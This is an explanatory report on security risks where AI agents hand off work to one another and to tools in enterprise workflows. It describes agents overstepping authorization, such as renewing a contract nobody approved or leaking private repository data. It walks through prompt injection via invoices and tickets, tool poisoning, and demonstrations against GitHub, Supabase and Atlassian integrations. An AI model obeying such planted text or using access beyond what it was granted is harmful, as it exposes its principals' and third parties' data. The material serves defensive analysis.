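# Security Risks at Agent-to-Agent and Tool Handoffs in Multi-Agent Enterprise Workflows

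## How work passes between agents and tools in a company

A multi-agent workflow is a business process in which several AI agents each do part of a job and pass it on to one another and to ordinary business software. Companies use or plan to use these workflows for tasks such as processing invoices, answering customers and writing code, and some of the agents may belong to other firms. Much of the security risk arises at the handoffs. A payment that nobody approved can go out even when every agent and the accounting system work as intended, because a condition on the job or information about who requested it was lost between one system and the next.

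A handoff is any point where one agent passes a task, data, authority or a result to another agent or to a tool. The risks depend on the two systems involved and on what passes between them.

### Agents and the software around them

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. In an office, it can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and create the ticket (Granados, 2026). An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can plan, call tools and read the results, which lets it carry out those steps itself.

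*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides the software around the model into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the loop, turning the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input, and may wait for a person's approval. The scaffold gives the model particular tools, a memory and other services. Many people say "harness" for both, and OpenAI's guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), uses the word for the whole layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. A harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the rest of the computer; isolation depends on where the harness runs and what controls surround it. The harness may run on an employee's laptop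 while the model runs in a provider's data centre, so even a single agent can have two operators.

OpenAI compares three ways of handling an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order, notices anything odd and decides whether to ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and the letters around it, picks among its tools and adapts when something is missing. Now suppose the agent finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The vendor may be on the permitted list and the amount under the limit. Every component allows the payment, yet nobody authorised the company to enter a new contract. The renewal crosses an authorization boundary, the limit between what the principal has allowed and what the principal has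 withheld or reserved for approval. (The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.)

### One tool call

A tool call is a structured request by an agent to a program, database or web service, usually through an API, the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the sequence. The model writes the name of an operation, such as "read" or "transfer funds", and its parameters. This request has no effect until an execution layer in the surrounding software picks it up and sends it to a function on the same machine or to a cloud service, for example. A cloud service typically checks an access token, a credential that lets its holder use the service within a stated scope and for a limited time. If the token is valid, the service acts and returns a result. The software adds the result to the model's context,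 the text the model works from, and the sequence starts again.

Muruaga draws two consequences for security: the order of the calls is not fixed in advance but emerges as the model works through the context, and that context includes outside material, such as retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents. A developer therefore cannot fully predict what an agent will do, as they could by reading an ordinary script, because its actions depend partly on text that has not arrived yet.

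MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Anthropic released it in November 2024. Before that, each AI application needed a separate connector for each tool, so ten applications and twenty tools could need two hundred connectors. With a shared standard, thirty pieces of software are enough. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes a host, the application in which the agent runs, from the clients it opens and the servers they connect to. A server provides access to a tool and lists the available operations. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification for tools, the model can find and call these operations based on its own interpretation of the task. The standard recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call. In the version that Model Context Protocol (2026) released on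 28 July, each request is self-contained and identifies the client. The sample call gives the name and version of an application but does not name a person. This version also lets a server respond to a call by requesting input, such as confirmation, after which the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

### One handoff between agents

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a request into parts and assigns them to other agents, called sub-agents, which may split their parts again. The delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which the principal's task and authority pass before an action happens. Inside one company, the link between two agents can be simple. Reid and colleagues count API calls, messages in ordinary language, and files that both agents read and write as links. A team that builds both agents can use any format it likes.

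A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, is an open standard that lets agents built by different teams or firms discover each other and delegate tasks. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version came out in March 2026, and in August the project moved to that foundation, which also houses MCP.

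*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how a client agent delegates work to a remote agent. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its identity, skills, address and login requirements. The client fetches the card, logs in and sends a message. For anything more than a quick reply, the remote agent opens a task with an identifier and reports the task's state, such as working, waiting for more input, completed or failed. It returns the result as an artifact, which might be a document or a block of data. Until the artifact arrives, the client sees only the task's state, and the remote agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden.

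This concealment is deliberate. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) treat it as the main difference between A2A and MCP in *A2ABREAK*, a security analysis of A2A. An MCP server is under the host's control, whereas an A2A agent is a peer. Firms can work together without exposing how their agents function, but a client cannot check what the other side did with its data. Most real systems will use both standards, since an agent that receives a task over A2A will usually call its own tools through MCP.

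### A vendor-payment workflow

In an invented but ordinary example, an employee in accounts payable types, "validate pending vendor payments and prepare the batch; issue nothing before the finance manager approves". The vendors are the companies the firm owes money to. The supplier in the table below is a different company, which sells a vendor-checking service.

| Part | What it does | Who runs it |
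|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Takes the request, assigns the work, collects the results | AI platform team |
| Intake agent | Reads invoices from email and extracts vendor, amount and bank account | Accounts payable team |
| Vendor-checking agent | Checks over A2A that each vendor exists and owns the bank account | The supplier, under a contract that the procurement team manages |
| Payment agent | Matches invoices to purchase orders and prepares the batch through MCP | Finance systems team |
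| Accounting system and its MCP server | Stores purchase orders, creates payment batches and releases them | Finance systems team |

The orchestrator first gets a list of pending invoices from the intake agent. It sends the vendor names and bank details to the supplier's agent, which returns a verdict on each. Then it hands the entries that passed to the payment agent, which looks up the purchase orders and creates a draft batch. The work should stop there until the finance manager has looked at the batch. Each part of the workflow writes its own log. A trace, a record that links the steps of one task across several systems through a shared identifier, exists only if the teams have agreed to make one.

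Five things pass between the orchestrator and the payment agent. The orchestrator sends the task in a sentence or two, probably in its own words rather than the employee's. It also sends the data, here the list of invoices with the supplier's verdicts, and should include the restriction that nothing may go out before the finance manager approves. An access token for the accounting system gives the payment agent the authority it needs to act. The payment agent later returns a result, such as a message that the batch is ready, with a total, and the orchestrator bases its next step on that result.

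The accounting system can verify a token, but a restriction written in a sentence works only as long as each model in the chain repeats it and acts on it. Suppose the payment agent's token covers both creating a batch and releasing one, because the same agent releases batches after approval. Then only the written restriction keeps a draft batch from being paid, unless the accounting system itself checks for the approval. Muruaga stresses that an approval step written as an instruction to a model is not equivalent to one that separate software enforces. OpenAI similarly notes that a token gives an agent access to a system without authorizing everything the agent could do there.

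### Untrusted text and borrowed authority

The intake agent reads a mailbox that anyone can email. That makes the mailbox a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted system and so need checking. The supplier's verdicts cross another trust boundary when they enter the company's systems. Muruaga treats every model output and sub-agent message as untrusted, including those from the company's own agents. By that standard, the handoff from the intake agent to the orchestrator is also a trust boundary, even though both are inside the same company. This standard is safer because the intake agent's list consists of what strangers wrote in their invoices.

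Prompt injection is text in a document, message or tool result that a model follows as an instruction although its principal did not give it. For example, an invoice might contain, below the amount, an instruction for any system that reads it to treat the vendor's new bank account as already verified. A clerk would find this strange, but a model receives it in the same stream of text as the real request and may act on it. If it does, the intake agent reports the account as verified to later agents, which have not seen the invoice.

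The third idea is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory. The compiler also let users name a file for their debugging output, and one user named the billing file in that same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

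In the payment workflow, the deputy is the payment agent. An outsider who can send an email has no access to the accounting system, but the payment agent does. If the outsider's text reaches the agent in a form it acts on, the accounting system receives a valid request made with a known agent's token. Muruaga extends the idea to combinations of actions: an agent with permission to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission.

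### How common such workflows are

The example is more ambitious than what most companies seem to have had running in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. They found that organisations have several agents but rarely try to coordinate them, and they had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Coding was the exception, since commercial coding products start worker agents for parts of a job. Some customer-facing systems also pass work between agents in a limited way. A router agent sends a query to a specialist, and often only one agent is active at a time. The specialist receives the whole original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. This safeguard would not work for the vendor check, because few companies would want to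 send a supplier their entire correspondence.

This evidence comes from conversations. The report's acknowledgements list ten people consulted on industry practice, and it describes its findings as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. Surveys give higher figures. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports an April and May survey of 204 leaders of American organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. The share orchestrating multiple agents across workflows had doubled in a quarter, from 9 to 18 percent, while the share deploying agents at all was nearly unchanged at 53 percent.

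The 18 percent figure is only a rough guide. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), which surveyed companies in 20 countries, put the share orchestrating multiple agents at 27 percent in March, around the time the American figure was 9 percent. A threefold gap between two surveys by the same firm suggests that the results depend a good deal on who responds or what they take "orchestrating" to mean. An executive who reports orchestrating multiple agents may be thinking of a router with two specialists, which Reid and colleagues would class as a discrete handoff.

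At the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of respondents from large organisations were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. These agents need not be connected to one another, though. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), based on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, describes a shift to multi-step workflows that span teams, but one agent with enough tools can run such a workflow alone. The data company Databricks has counted actual use among its customers. According to Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI*, multi-agent use among them grew by 327 percent over four months of 2025, but the article does not include the starting level.

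Evidence of the protocols' adoption is also uneven. MCP's maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits, which shows that tool connections are routine even if automated builds inflate the number. For A2A, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. But the foundation hosts the project, and an organisation can support a standard without running anything on it. The most concrete deployment the Agentic AI Foundation describes is on phones, where Huawei's assistant passes tasks to agents inside apps.

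Companies, on the other hand, already commonly run several agent platforms. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported for VentureBeat that the median enterprise in the outlet's survey runs three orchestration platforms at once, partly because it does not trust any single vendor's security and permissions. Where those platforms exchange work, a handoff can pass between two vendors' products within the same company.

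On these figures, perhaps a tenth to a quarter of large companies say they coordinate several agents, and the share is growing. None of the surveys measures how many of these companies hand work to another company's agent, as the payment workflow does. The consultations by Reid and colleagues suggest that few did in mid-2026.

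## How to tell a connection failure from a model failure

When a chain of agents pays the wrong account or leaks a file, the company has to decide whether to move to a better model, cut back one agent's permissions, or change what passes between the agents. *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* (RK, 2026) argues that the weak point is usually the workflow and rarely the model, so the same failures would remain even if the company switched to a more capable and better-aligned model. *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

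Some failures come from a single model, and others from the connections between agents. An agent may obey an instruction hidden in an invoice whether or not other agents are involved. But if a bank account number reaches an outsider only because three agents exchange messages, checking any one of them alone would probably miss the problem.

### From the entry point to the harm

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on multi-agent security and offers a way to sort such cases. It describes an attack by where the adversary starts, which interfaces the adversary's influence crosses, and which system-wide failure results.

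The adversary may be a user of the system, an outsider who controls an email or web page, or someone who controls one of the agents or shared infrastructure such as a router or memory store. The adversary's influence can then cross six interfaces, shown here with the vendor-payment workflow.

| Interface | What happens there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A user, agent or document enters the system | An invoice arrives in the mailbox |
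| Message transfer | One agent sends information to another | The intake agent sends its list to the orchestrator |
| State propagation | Stored information affects a later step | Next month's run relies on a saved note that a vendor is genuine |
| Authority transfer and action | An agent delegates or uses a permission | The payment agent creates a batch with its token |
| Collective commitment | Several outputs become one decision | Two agents' agreement counts as clearance |
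| Detection and intervention | A check observes, blocks or reverses a step | A monitor holds the batch |

Yang and colleagues group the resulting failures into seven families. Harmful influence may spread beyond the agent it entered, or agents that should judge independently may stop doing so. An attacker may corrupt a group decision or divert the system from its goal. Confidential information may reach the wrong party, authority may be used for a purpose it wasn't granted for, and one attack may use up resources that other agents need.

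When a poisoned invoice leads to a payment, the attack starts with an outsider, passes through admission, message transfer and the use of authority, and results in an authorization failure. Each step can look valid by itself, and only someone who traces the origin of the text and the authority along the entire path can see the violation.

Knowing the path still does not settle the cause. The same invoice might have fooled a single agent that did all the work.

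### Removing the connection

Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. An inherited failure already exists in the single agent and stays much the same without the connection. An amplified failure could also happen without the connection, but the connection makes it more likely, more harmful or longer-lasting. A failure created by composition appears only when agents or steps combine. An inherently multi-agent failure, such as collusion or a rigged vote, violates a property that exists only among several agents.

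An experimenter can tell whether a failure is inherited, amplified, or created by composition by removing the connection and repeating the attack. An inherited failure persists, an amplified one shrinks, and one created by composition disappears. This test does not work for a rigged vote, because there is no vote without the other agents. In that case, the experimenter has to keep the group and change how the agents interact, for example by hiding one agent's messages from another.

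*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports a case of amplification. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, seemed cautious when working alone on a task that involved running code. In a multi-agent system, two versions of the attack succeeded in 72 and 80 percent of runs, nearly forty times the single-agent rate. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests for composition under four conditions: neither of two text fragments present, each one alone, and both together. If the attack occurs only when both fragments are present, the combination is responsible.

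However, the test's result depends on what replaces the connection. The experimenter could run the agents separately or merge them into one agent with all their tools, and the two comparisons can give different results.

### Three permissions that pass review

Suppose a company runs three agents. A records agent may read suppliers' bank details, a summary agent may write summaries of what other agents send it, and an email agent may send messages to outside addresses. A reviewer looks at each grant. The records agent has no way to send anything out, the summary agent cannot open the records, and the email agent has no access to bank details. All three pass. The company then connects them so that suppliers receive a monthly status report:

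```
bank details → records agent → summary agent → email agent → outside address
```

This is a directed graph. Its points are data, agents and destinations, and an arrow from one point to another means that information can pass that way. A point *v* is reachable from a point *u* if there is a sequence of points *u* = *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ = *v* with an arrow from each to the next. The company requires that bank details never reach an outside address, so "outside address" must not be reachable from "bank details". The reviewer checked the agents one at a time, but this requirement concerns the whole path. No arrow joins the two points directly, so no single grant breaks the rule, but the grants together create a path that does.

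The leak can happen by accident if the summary agent includes an account number because it seems useful and the email agent then sends the summary it received. It can also be deliberate, if a supplier has typed an instruction into a free-text field of its own record.

Removing the connection between the summary agent and the email agent makes the leak impossible, so compared with the unconnected agents, composition created the weakness. But one agent with all three permissions could leak the same details, so compared with that agent, the three-agent version inherited the weakness. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned about this combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating externally. Splitting the permissions across agents makes the combination easier to miss in a review, because someone assessing the agents separately might never see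 all three permissions together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has the same gap if a company applies it agent by agent. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. Each of the three agents seems to comply when judged by its own grants. The rule is meant to break the chain from untrusted input through private data to an outside action, so it makes more sense to apply it to the connected group.

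In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar arrangement, with a database agent, an orchestrator and a notification agent. Each agent ran CaMeL, a defence that splits an agent into two models. The planning model receives only the user's instruction and writes a fixed program of tool calls, while the second model reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted a request in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

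The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs with or without the planted text. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats an incoming message as its user's instruction, so its planning model took the planted text as a request and added an email to the outsider. The handoff did not record which part of the message came from the database.

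Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data, there is a request that lets that data shape an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure by itself. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent to use any of its tools and to pass one tool's result to another. It does not show that such requests are common in ordinary work.

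In their benchmark, which tested five models with 949 attack runs per model in each set-up, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to zero when the handoffs also kept instructions and data apart. Every attack that got past the individual defences did so at a handoff. Securing the agents individually removed nearly all the successful attacks, which favours Cosgrove's view more than RK's. But the benchmark adapts its attacks from a single-agent test, and an attacker who targeted the handoff would probably succeed more often.

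### What a graph can miss

*FAVA* (2026) turns reachability into a rule that software can enforce by denying any network transmission that a secret can reach. The guarantee holds only for the recorded graph. If two agents share a folder that nobody listed, the graph lacks an arrow and the check may pass a dangerous system.

The opposite error is to assume that a path between agents proves the data travels along it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats reachability between agents as a conservative screen, because successive arrows may stand for different files or conversations. If the records agent sends the summary agent only delivery dates, the path exists but the account numbers never travel along it.

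Some harms require two things at once, and a simple graph represents these badly. Suppose a bank changes a payee's details only for someone who has both the account number and a confirmation code, and two agents hold one each. An arrow from the account number to the change would raise a false alarm about the first agent, and leaving it out would hide the danger when the agents work together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several points and applies only when all of them are present. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two items, *f* is the forbidden action and cl(*A*) is everything obtainable from a set *A*, then:

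- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

Two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together. Spera found joint requirements, the structure that makes this possible, in 42.6 percent of 900 task runs from two public benchmarks. These were ordinary dependencies between tools, so the figure shows how common the structure is but not how often it causes harm. Spera has a provisional patent on this way of checking systems, and therefore a commercial interest.

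### The same model in different arrangements

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, compared single agents with multi-agent systems built on the same model. They tested 13 arrangements on harmful tasks: 100 in a web browser, 160 in code writing and 44 on a desktop computer. The arrangements differed in the agents' roles, the pattern of communication and how much of one another's memory the agents could see. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed when agents kept their memory private.

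| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The executor carries out the orchestrator's whole plan, while each specialist has only some of the tools. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, agents delegate to one another without an orchestrator.

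Using two specialists nearly quadrupled the harm in the browser, but the system also completed slightly more harmless tasks, 95.2 percent against 92.9 percent for the single agent. A company that tested only performance would have chosen the more dangerous design. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a specialist told to click a button cannot see what the click is for. That explanation is plausible but seems incomplete, because the largest change came earlier, at the planning stage. GPT-4o saw the full request as orchestrator in both designs, yet it refused 94 percent of the browser requests when it directed one executor and only 40 percent when it directed two specialists.

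No arrangement was safest in every environment. The chain was the least safe design for code, but in the browser it was safer than either specialist team with an orchestrator. With more shared memory, safety improved consistently in one of six combinations of environment and communication pattern, worsened in two and showed no clear change in three.

In the browser, the orchestrator with one executor completed 5 harmful tasks and the mesh 7, fewer than the single agent's 10. With 100 tasks, differences of three or five could easily be chance, unlike the jump from 10 to 38. The advantage also did not hold for Qwen3-VL, where adding an executor raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 9 to 21 percent.

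*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) provides better evidence for safer designs. It tested five models, all now old, on 1,000 scenarios with private data, and checked final outputs and messages between agents for information that the task did not require. Multi-agent systems leaked such information in 27.2 percent of final outputs, compared with 43.2 percent for single agents, but the messages between agents contained it in 68.8 percent of cases. In one workflow, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent, then returned an appointment confirmation that contained no unnecessary information.

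Whether that makes the multi-agent version worse depends on who runs the receiving agent. A message between two agents on the same company server exposes data unnecessarily, while a message to a supplier's agent discloses it to another firm. El Yagoubi and colleagues consider the final output the only fair technical basis for comparison with a single agent, because a single agent sends no messages to other agents.

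### Whether the risks are new, and whether better models would remove them

The argument that these are old problems has strong support. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988. OpenAI tells security managers that the underlying concepts, such as access management and secure software development, should be familiar to them. Even Spera, who presents the formal result as a first, acknowledges that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades.

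*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) takes the opposite position. In its example, a compliance agent picks up an instruction from a tool's output and approves something it should not. The orchestrator trusts the approval and passes it on unchecked. The paper considers this pattern impossible in a single-model system. The exact sequence does need a second agent, but a single agent that read the same output might have approved the same thing and caused the same harm. Only a single-agent comparison could rule that out.

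This type of failure is old, but it can now occur in more places. A model may decide during the task what goes into each message between agents. Existing access rules still apply, but a reviewer can no longer tell from them what will cross the connection.

Better models remove many failures. In the browser test by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of harmful tasks in any arrangement, and it completed none across the role arrangements in the code test. It did worse in the desktop test, completing 11.4 percent alone and 15.9 percent with one executor, though the difference is only between five tasks and seven. In the benchmark by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence. They caution that this does not show general robustness, because attackers who adapt to the model may succeed where a fixed set of attacks fails.

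Adversarial testing supports that caution. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts. The 13 models failed at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, under rules that let attackers see the full conversation. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models over 41,824 attack runs, likewise found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust.

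A better model also helps less when nobody has deceived it. The email agent in the status-report example sends the summary as asked and may have no way to tell that the account number was confidential. *MasDrift* (2026) studies authorization failures that arise from delegation itself, with no attacker present. RK's claim that connection failures persist when the model is changed holds best for these cases, but it is too strong for prompt injection, where the choice of model makes a large difference.

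### What current studies do not isolate

Of the 197 works in the review, 44 mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Yang and colleagues found that 21 of these examine attacks that could also happen to a single agent, but only six compare the multi-agent system with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works in a multi-agent system, but not that the system made it worse. In another count, of 36 studies of effects with no meaningful single-agent version, only 12 include a comparison that focuses on the relation between agents.

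Dividing a job among specialist agents changes the instructions, the tools each agent holds and the route messages take, so even in a matched comparison, the difference Hagag and colleagues measured reflects all of these changes together. Their attacker was always a malicious user, and they did not test text planted in documents, which is the more obvious danger for an agent that reads a public mailbox.

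Results are also hard to combine across studies. Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different events, so their rates may not be comparable. Twenty record the full sequence of steps, but Yang and colleagues found only one of those that explicitly reports which steps depended on which.

Finally, 42 of the 44 studies keep the same set of agents throughout, and the other two let a system create new agents only under a single administrator. They therefore provide little evidence about the vendor-checking step in the payment workflow, where a company must admit an agent that another firm runs, decide how far to trust it and later withdraw its access.

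## Tool connections and chains of API calls

Before the payment agent can create a batch, it has to connect to the accounting system's MCP server. Most companies that use agents have connections like this, even if their agents don't work together, and attackers have already exploited some of them.

### What the client takes on trust

The exchange starts with a list. The client asks the server which tools are available, and the server returns a definition of each one. A definition for the accounting system might look like this:

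```
name:         create_batch
description:  Creates a draft payment batch from matched invoices.
inputs:       vendor_id (text), amount (number), account (text)
annotations:  read-only: no, destructive: no
```

The client puts the definitions into the model's context. The tool call then runs as described earlier, and its result enters the same context.

A tool's description helps the model choose a tool, but whoever writes it can also use it for prompt injection, for example by adding an instruction to include the contents of an unrelated file in every call. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The client and the model both work as designed, but nothing checks that the description requires only what the tool needs.

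A poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it. Tool descriptions from all connected servers usually share one context, so a currency-conversion server's description could include an instruction about which bank account to enter when calling the accounting server's `create_batch` tool. The accounting server would then receive a well-formed call from its usual client, with no sign that another server's text had influenced it.

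Tool names can cause confusion even without an attacker. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the final specification for this exchange, a name should be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A client that combines their tools should add a prefix to tell them apart, but the prefix should not be the server's own name, since two servers may share that too.

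Tool annotations are labels that a client can use to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool automatically but show a warning before running a destructive one. If a server supplies no labels, the client should assume that the tool can destroy data and reach outside systems. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Clients must therefore not rely on labels from untrusted servers, but in practice most clients trust any server that someone has installed.

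Approval has a similar weakness, because a server may change its tools after the user approves them. A server that supports change notices should send one to every client that has subscribed to them, and each tool list carries an expiry time (five minutes in the specification's example). These features keep the client's list current, but the client does not have to ask the user again when a description changes, and the server does not have to sign its definitions. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that an update gives users a chance to check a tool again only if they or their software inspect the changes, which few do. A client could store a fingerprint of each approved definition and stop if it no longer matches. This would catch a changed description, but not changed code behind the same description.

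The specification also requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. It only recommends that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user the inputs, check results before the model reads them and keep a log. The agent's owner therefore depends on whoever runs the server, which may be another company, for the mandatory protections, while the protections the owner could control are optional.

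In the last step, the server returns the result. The server can publish a schema, a formal description of the fields a result will contain, and the client should check the result against it. This check catches a missing amount or a word where a number belongs, but not an instruction in a "notes" field, because the schema accepts any text there.

### Permitted calls that add up to a leak

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates how this can go wrong on GitHub, a service where developers store code in repositories. Anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public repository. The researchers placed an issue containing a prompt injection in a public repository whose owner also had private ones. They then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, to look at the open issues. It made three kinds of call:

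```
read public issues → read private repositories → open a public pull request
```

A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and on a public repository anyone can read it. This one contained the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The owner's login covered every call, and GitHub's server correctly allowed each one. Ordinary access checks evaluate one call and one token at a time, not the sequence of calls. A rule barring the agent from writing to a public repository after reading a private one would have stopped this leak, but no component enforced one. Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone.

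A user might have stopped the leak, because Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks for confirmation of each call by default. However, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. The researchers demonstrated the attack on repositories they had set up for the purpose, so no real victim's data was exposed.

Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells software for this purpose. The limit would prevent the leak, but it would also block legitimate jobs such as copying a fix from a private project to its public version. GitHub (2025) introduced a narrower measure that August, which checks for secrets such as access tokens in tool calls that involve public repositories. This scan would probably have let the demonstration's pull request through, because a salary is not a credential.

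In a second demonstration, the security company General Analysis needed only one server, run by the database provider Supabase. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) describes the scenario, in which a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects to the database through a role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user may see. An instruction planted in one ticket causes the agent to read private data and write it into a field the attacker can see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) outlines the same attack.

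In this case, also a demonstration, the database behaved as designed, since that role is meant to bypass the row rules. Nobody had limited the agent to the access it needed to read tickets, and nothing kept the customer's text separate from the developer's request.

Supabase now recommends a read-only mode by default, in which the server runs queries as a database user that cannot write. This stops the agent from leaking private data by writing it into the ticket. The agent can still read the data, though, and can send it out by email if it has an email tool. Such settings also protect only the users who turn them on, and about 17 percent of users enable the comparable mode on GitHub's server, according to Model Context Protocol.

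*Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (Willison, 2025) covers a similar demonstration against Atlassian, a business-software company. An outsider submits a support ticket containing a hidden instruction, an employee asks an agent to deal with the ticket, and the agent follows the instruction with the employee's permissions. The agent then puts the stolen data in the outsider's ticket. Support desks are particularly exposed because replies normally go in the same ticket that brought in the untrusted text.

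Recent models resist such text more often, with failure rates between 0.5 and 8.5 percent in the public competition described earlier. But a person who can file one ticket can usually file many. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 39 percent at the lowest rate and over 99.9 percent at the highest. These figures are probably too high for a real support desk, because attempts are not independent (if one wording fails, similar ones tend to fail too) and the competitors could see the full conversation, which an outsider normally can't. Even so, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection when anyone can keep trying.

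### Faults in the server

A tool connection can leak data even when no model misinterprets its input. The work-management company Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and took it offline on 4 June after finding a bug. UpGuard (2025), citing Asana's notices, reported that the bug could have exposed data from other customers' accounts to users, within the types of project and task that their own permissions covered. The SANS security newsletter *NewsBites* attributed the bug to incomplete enforcement of access controls.

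The missing check was tenant isolation, which compares the organisation that owns a record with the organisation requesting it. Without it, an agent could ask an ordinary question and receive an answer that included another company's data. The client had no independent way to check who owned each record.

Asana reported no sign that anyone had viewed the exposed data. It asked customers to delete anything that did not belong to them, but this is harder when an agent has retrieved the data, because a model may already have included another customer's task in a summary. SANS therefore advised customers to review AI-generated summaries as well as access logs.

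On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories about its official TypeScript development kit, which companies use to build their own servers. *MCP-SDK* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, lists one flaw that could deliver one client's response to another client, and a second that let a server accept tokens issued for a different service. Fixing three of the five flaws requires developers to change their own code or settings as well as install the new version. The advisories apply to servers and clients that communicate over HTTP, not to servers that run locally and exchange data directly with the client.

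The clearest documented case of harm from a server fault in 2026 occurred at Mittwald, a German web-hosting company. Its MCP server let customers connect AI assistants to the platform they use to manage their websites. According to the company's timeline in KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), an attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October, then behaved like an ordinary customer and created test accounts. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November, blocked the first account and shut the server down. A second attack followed on the night before 12 November.

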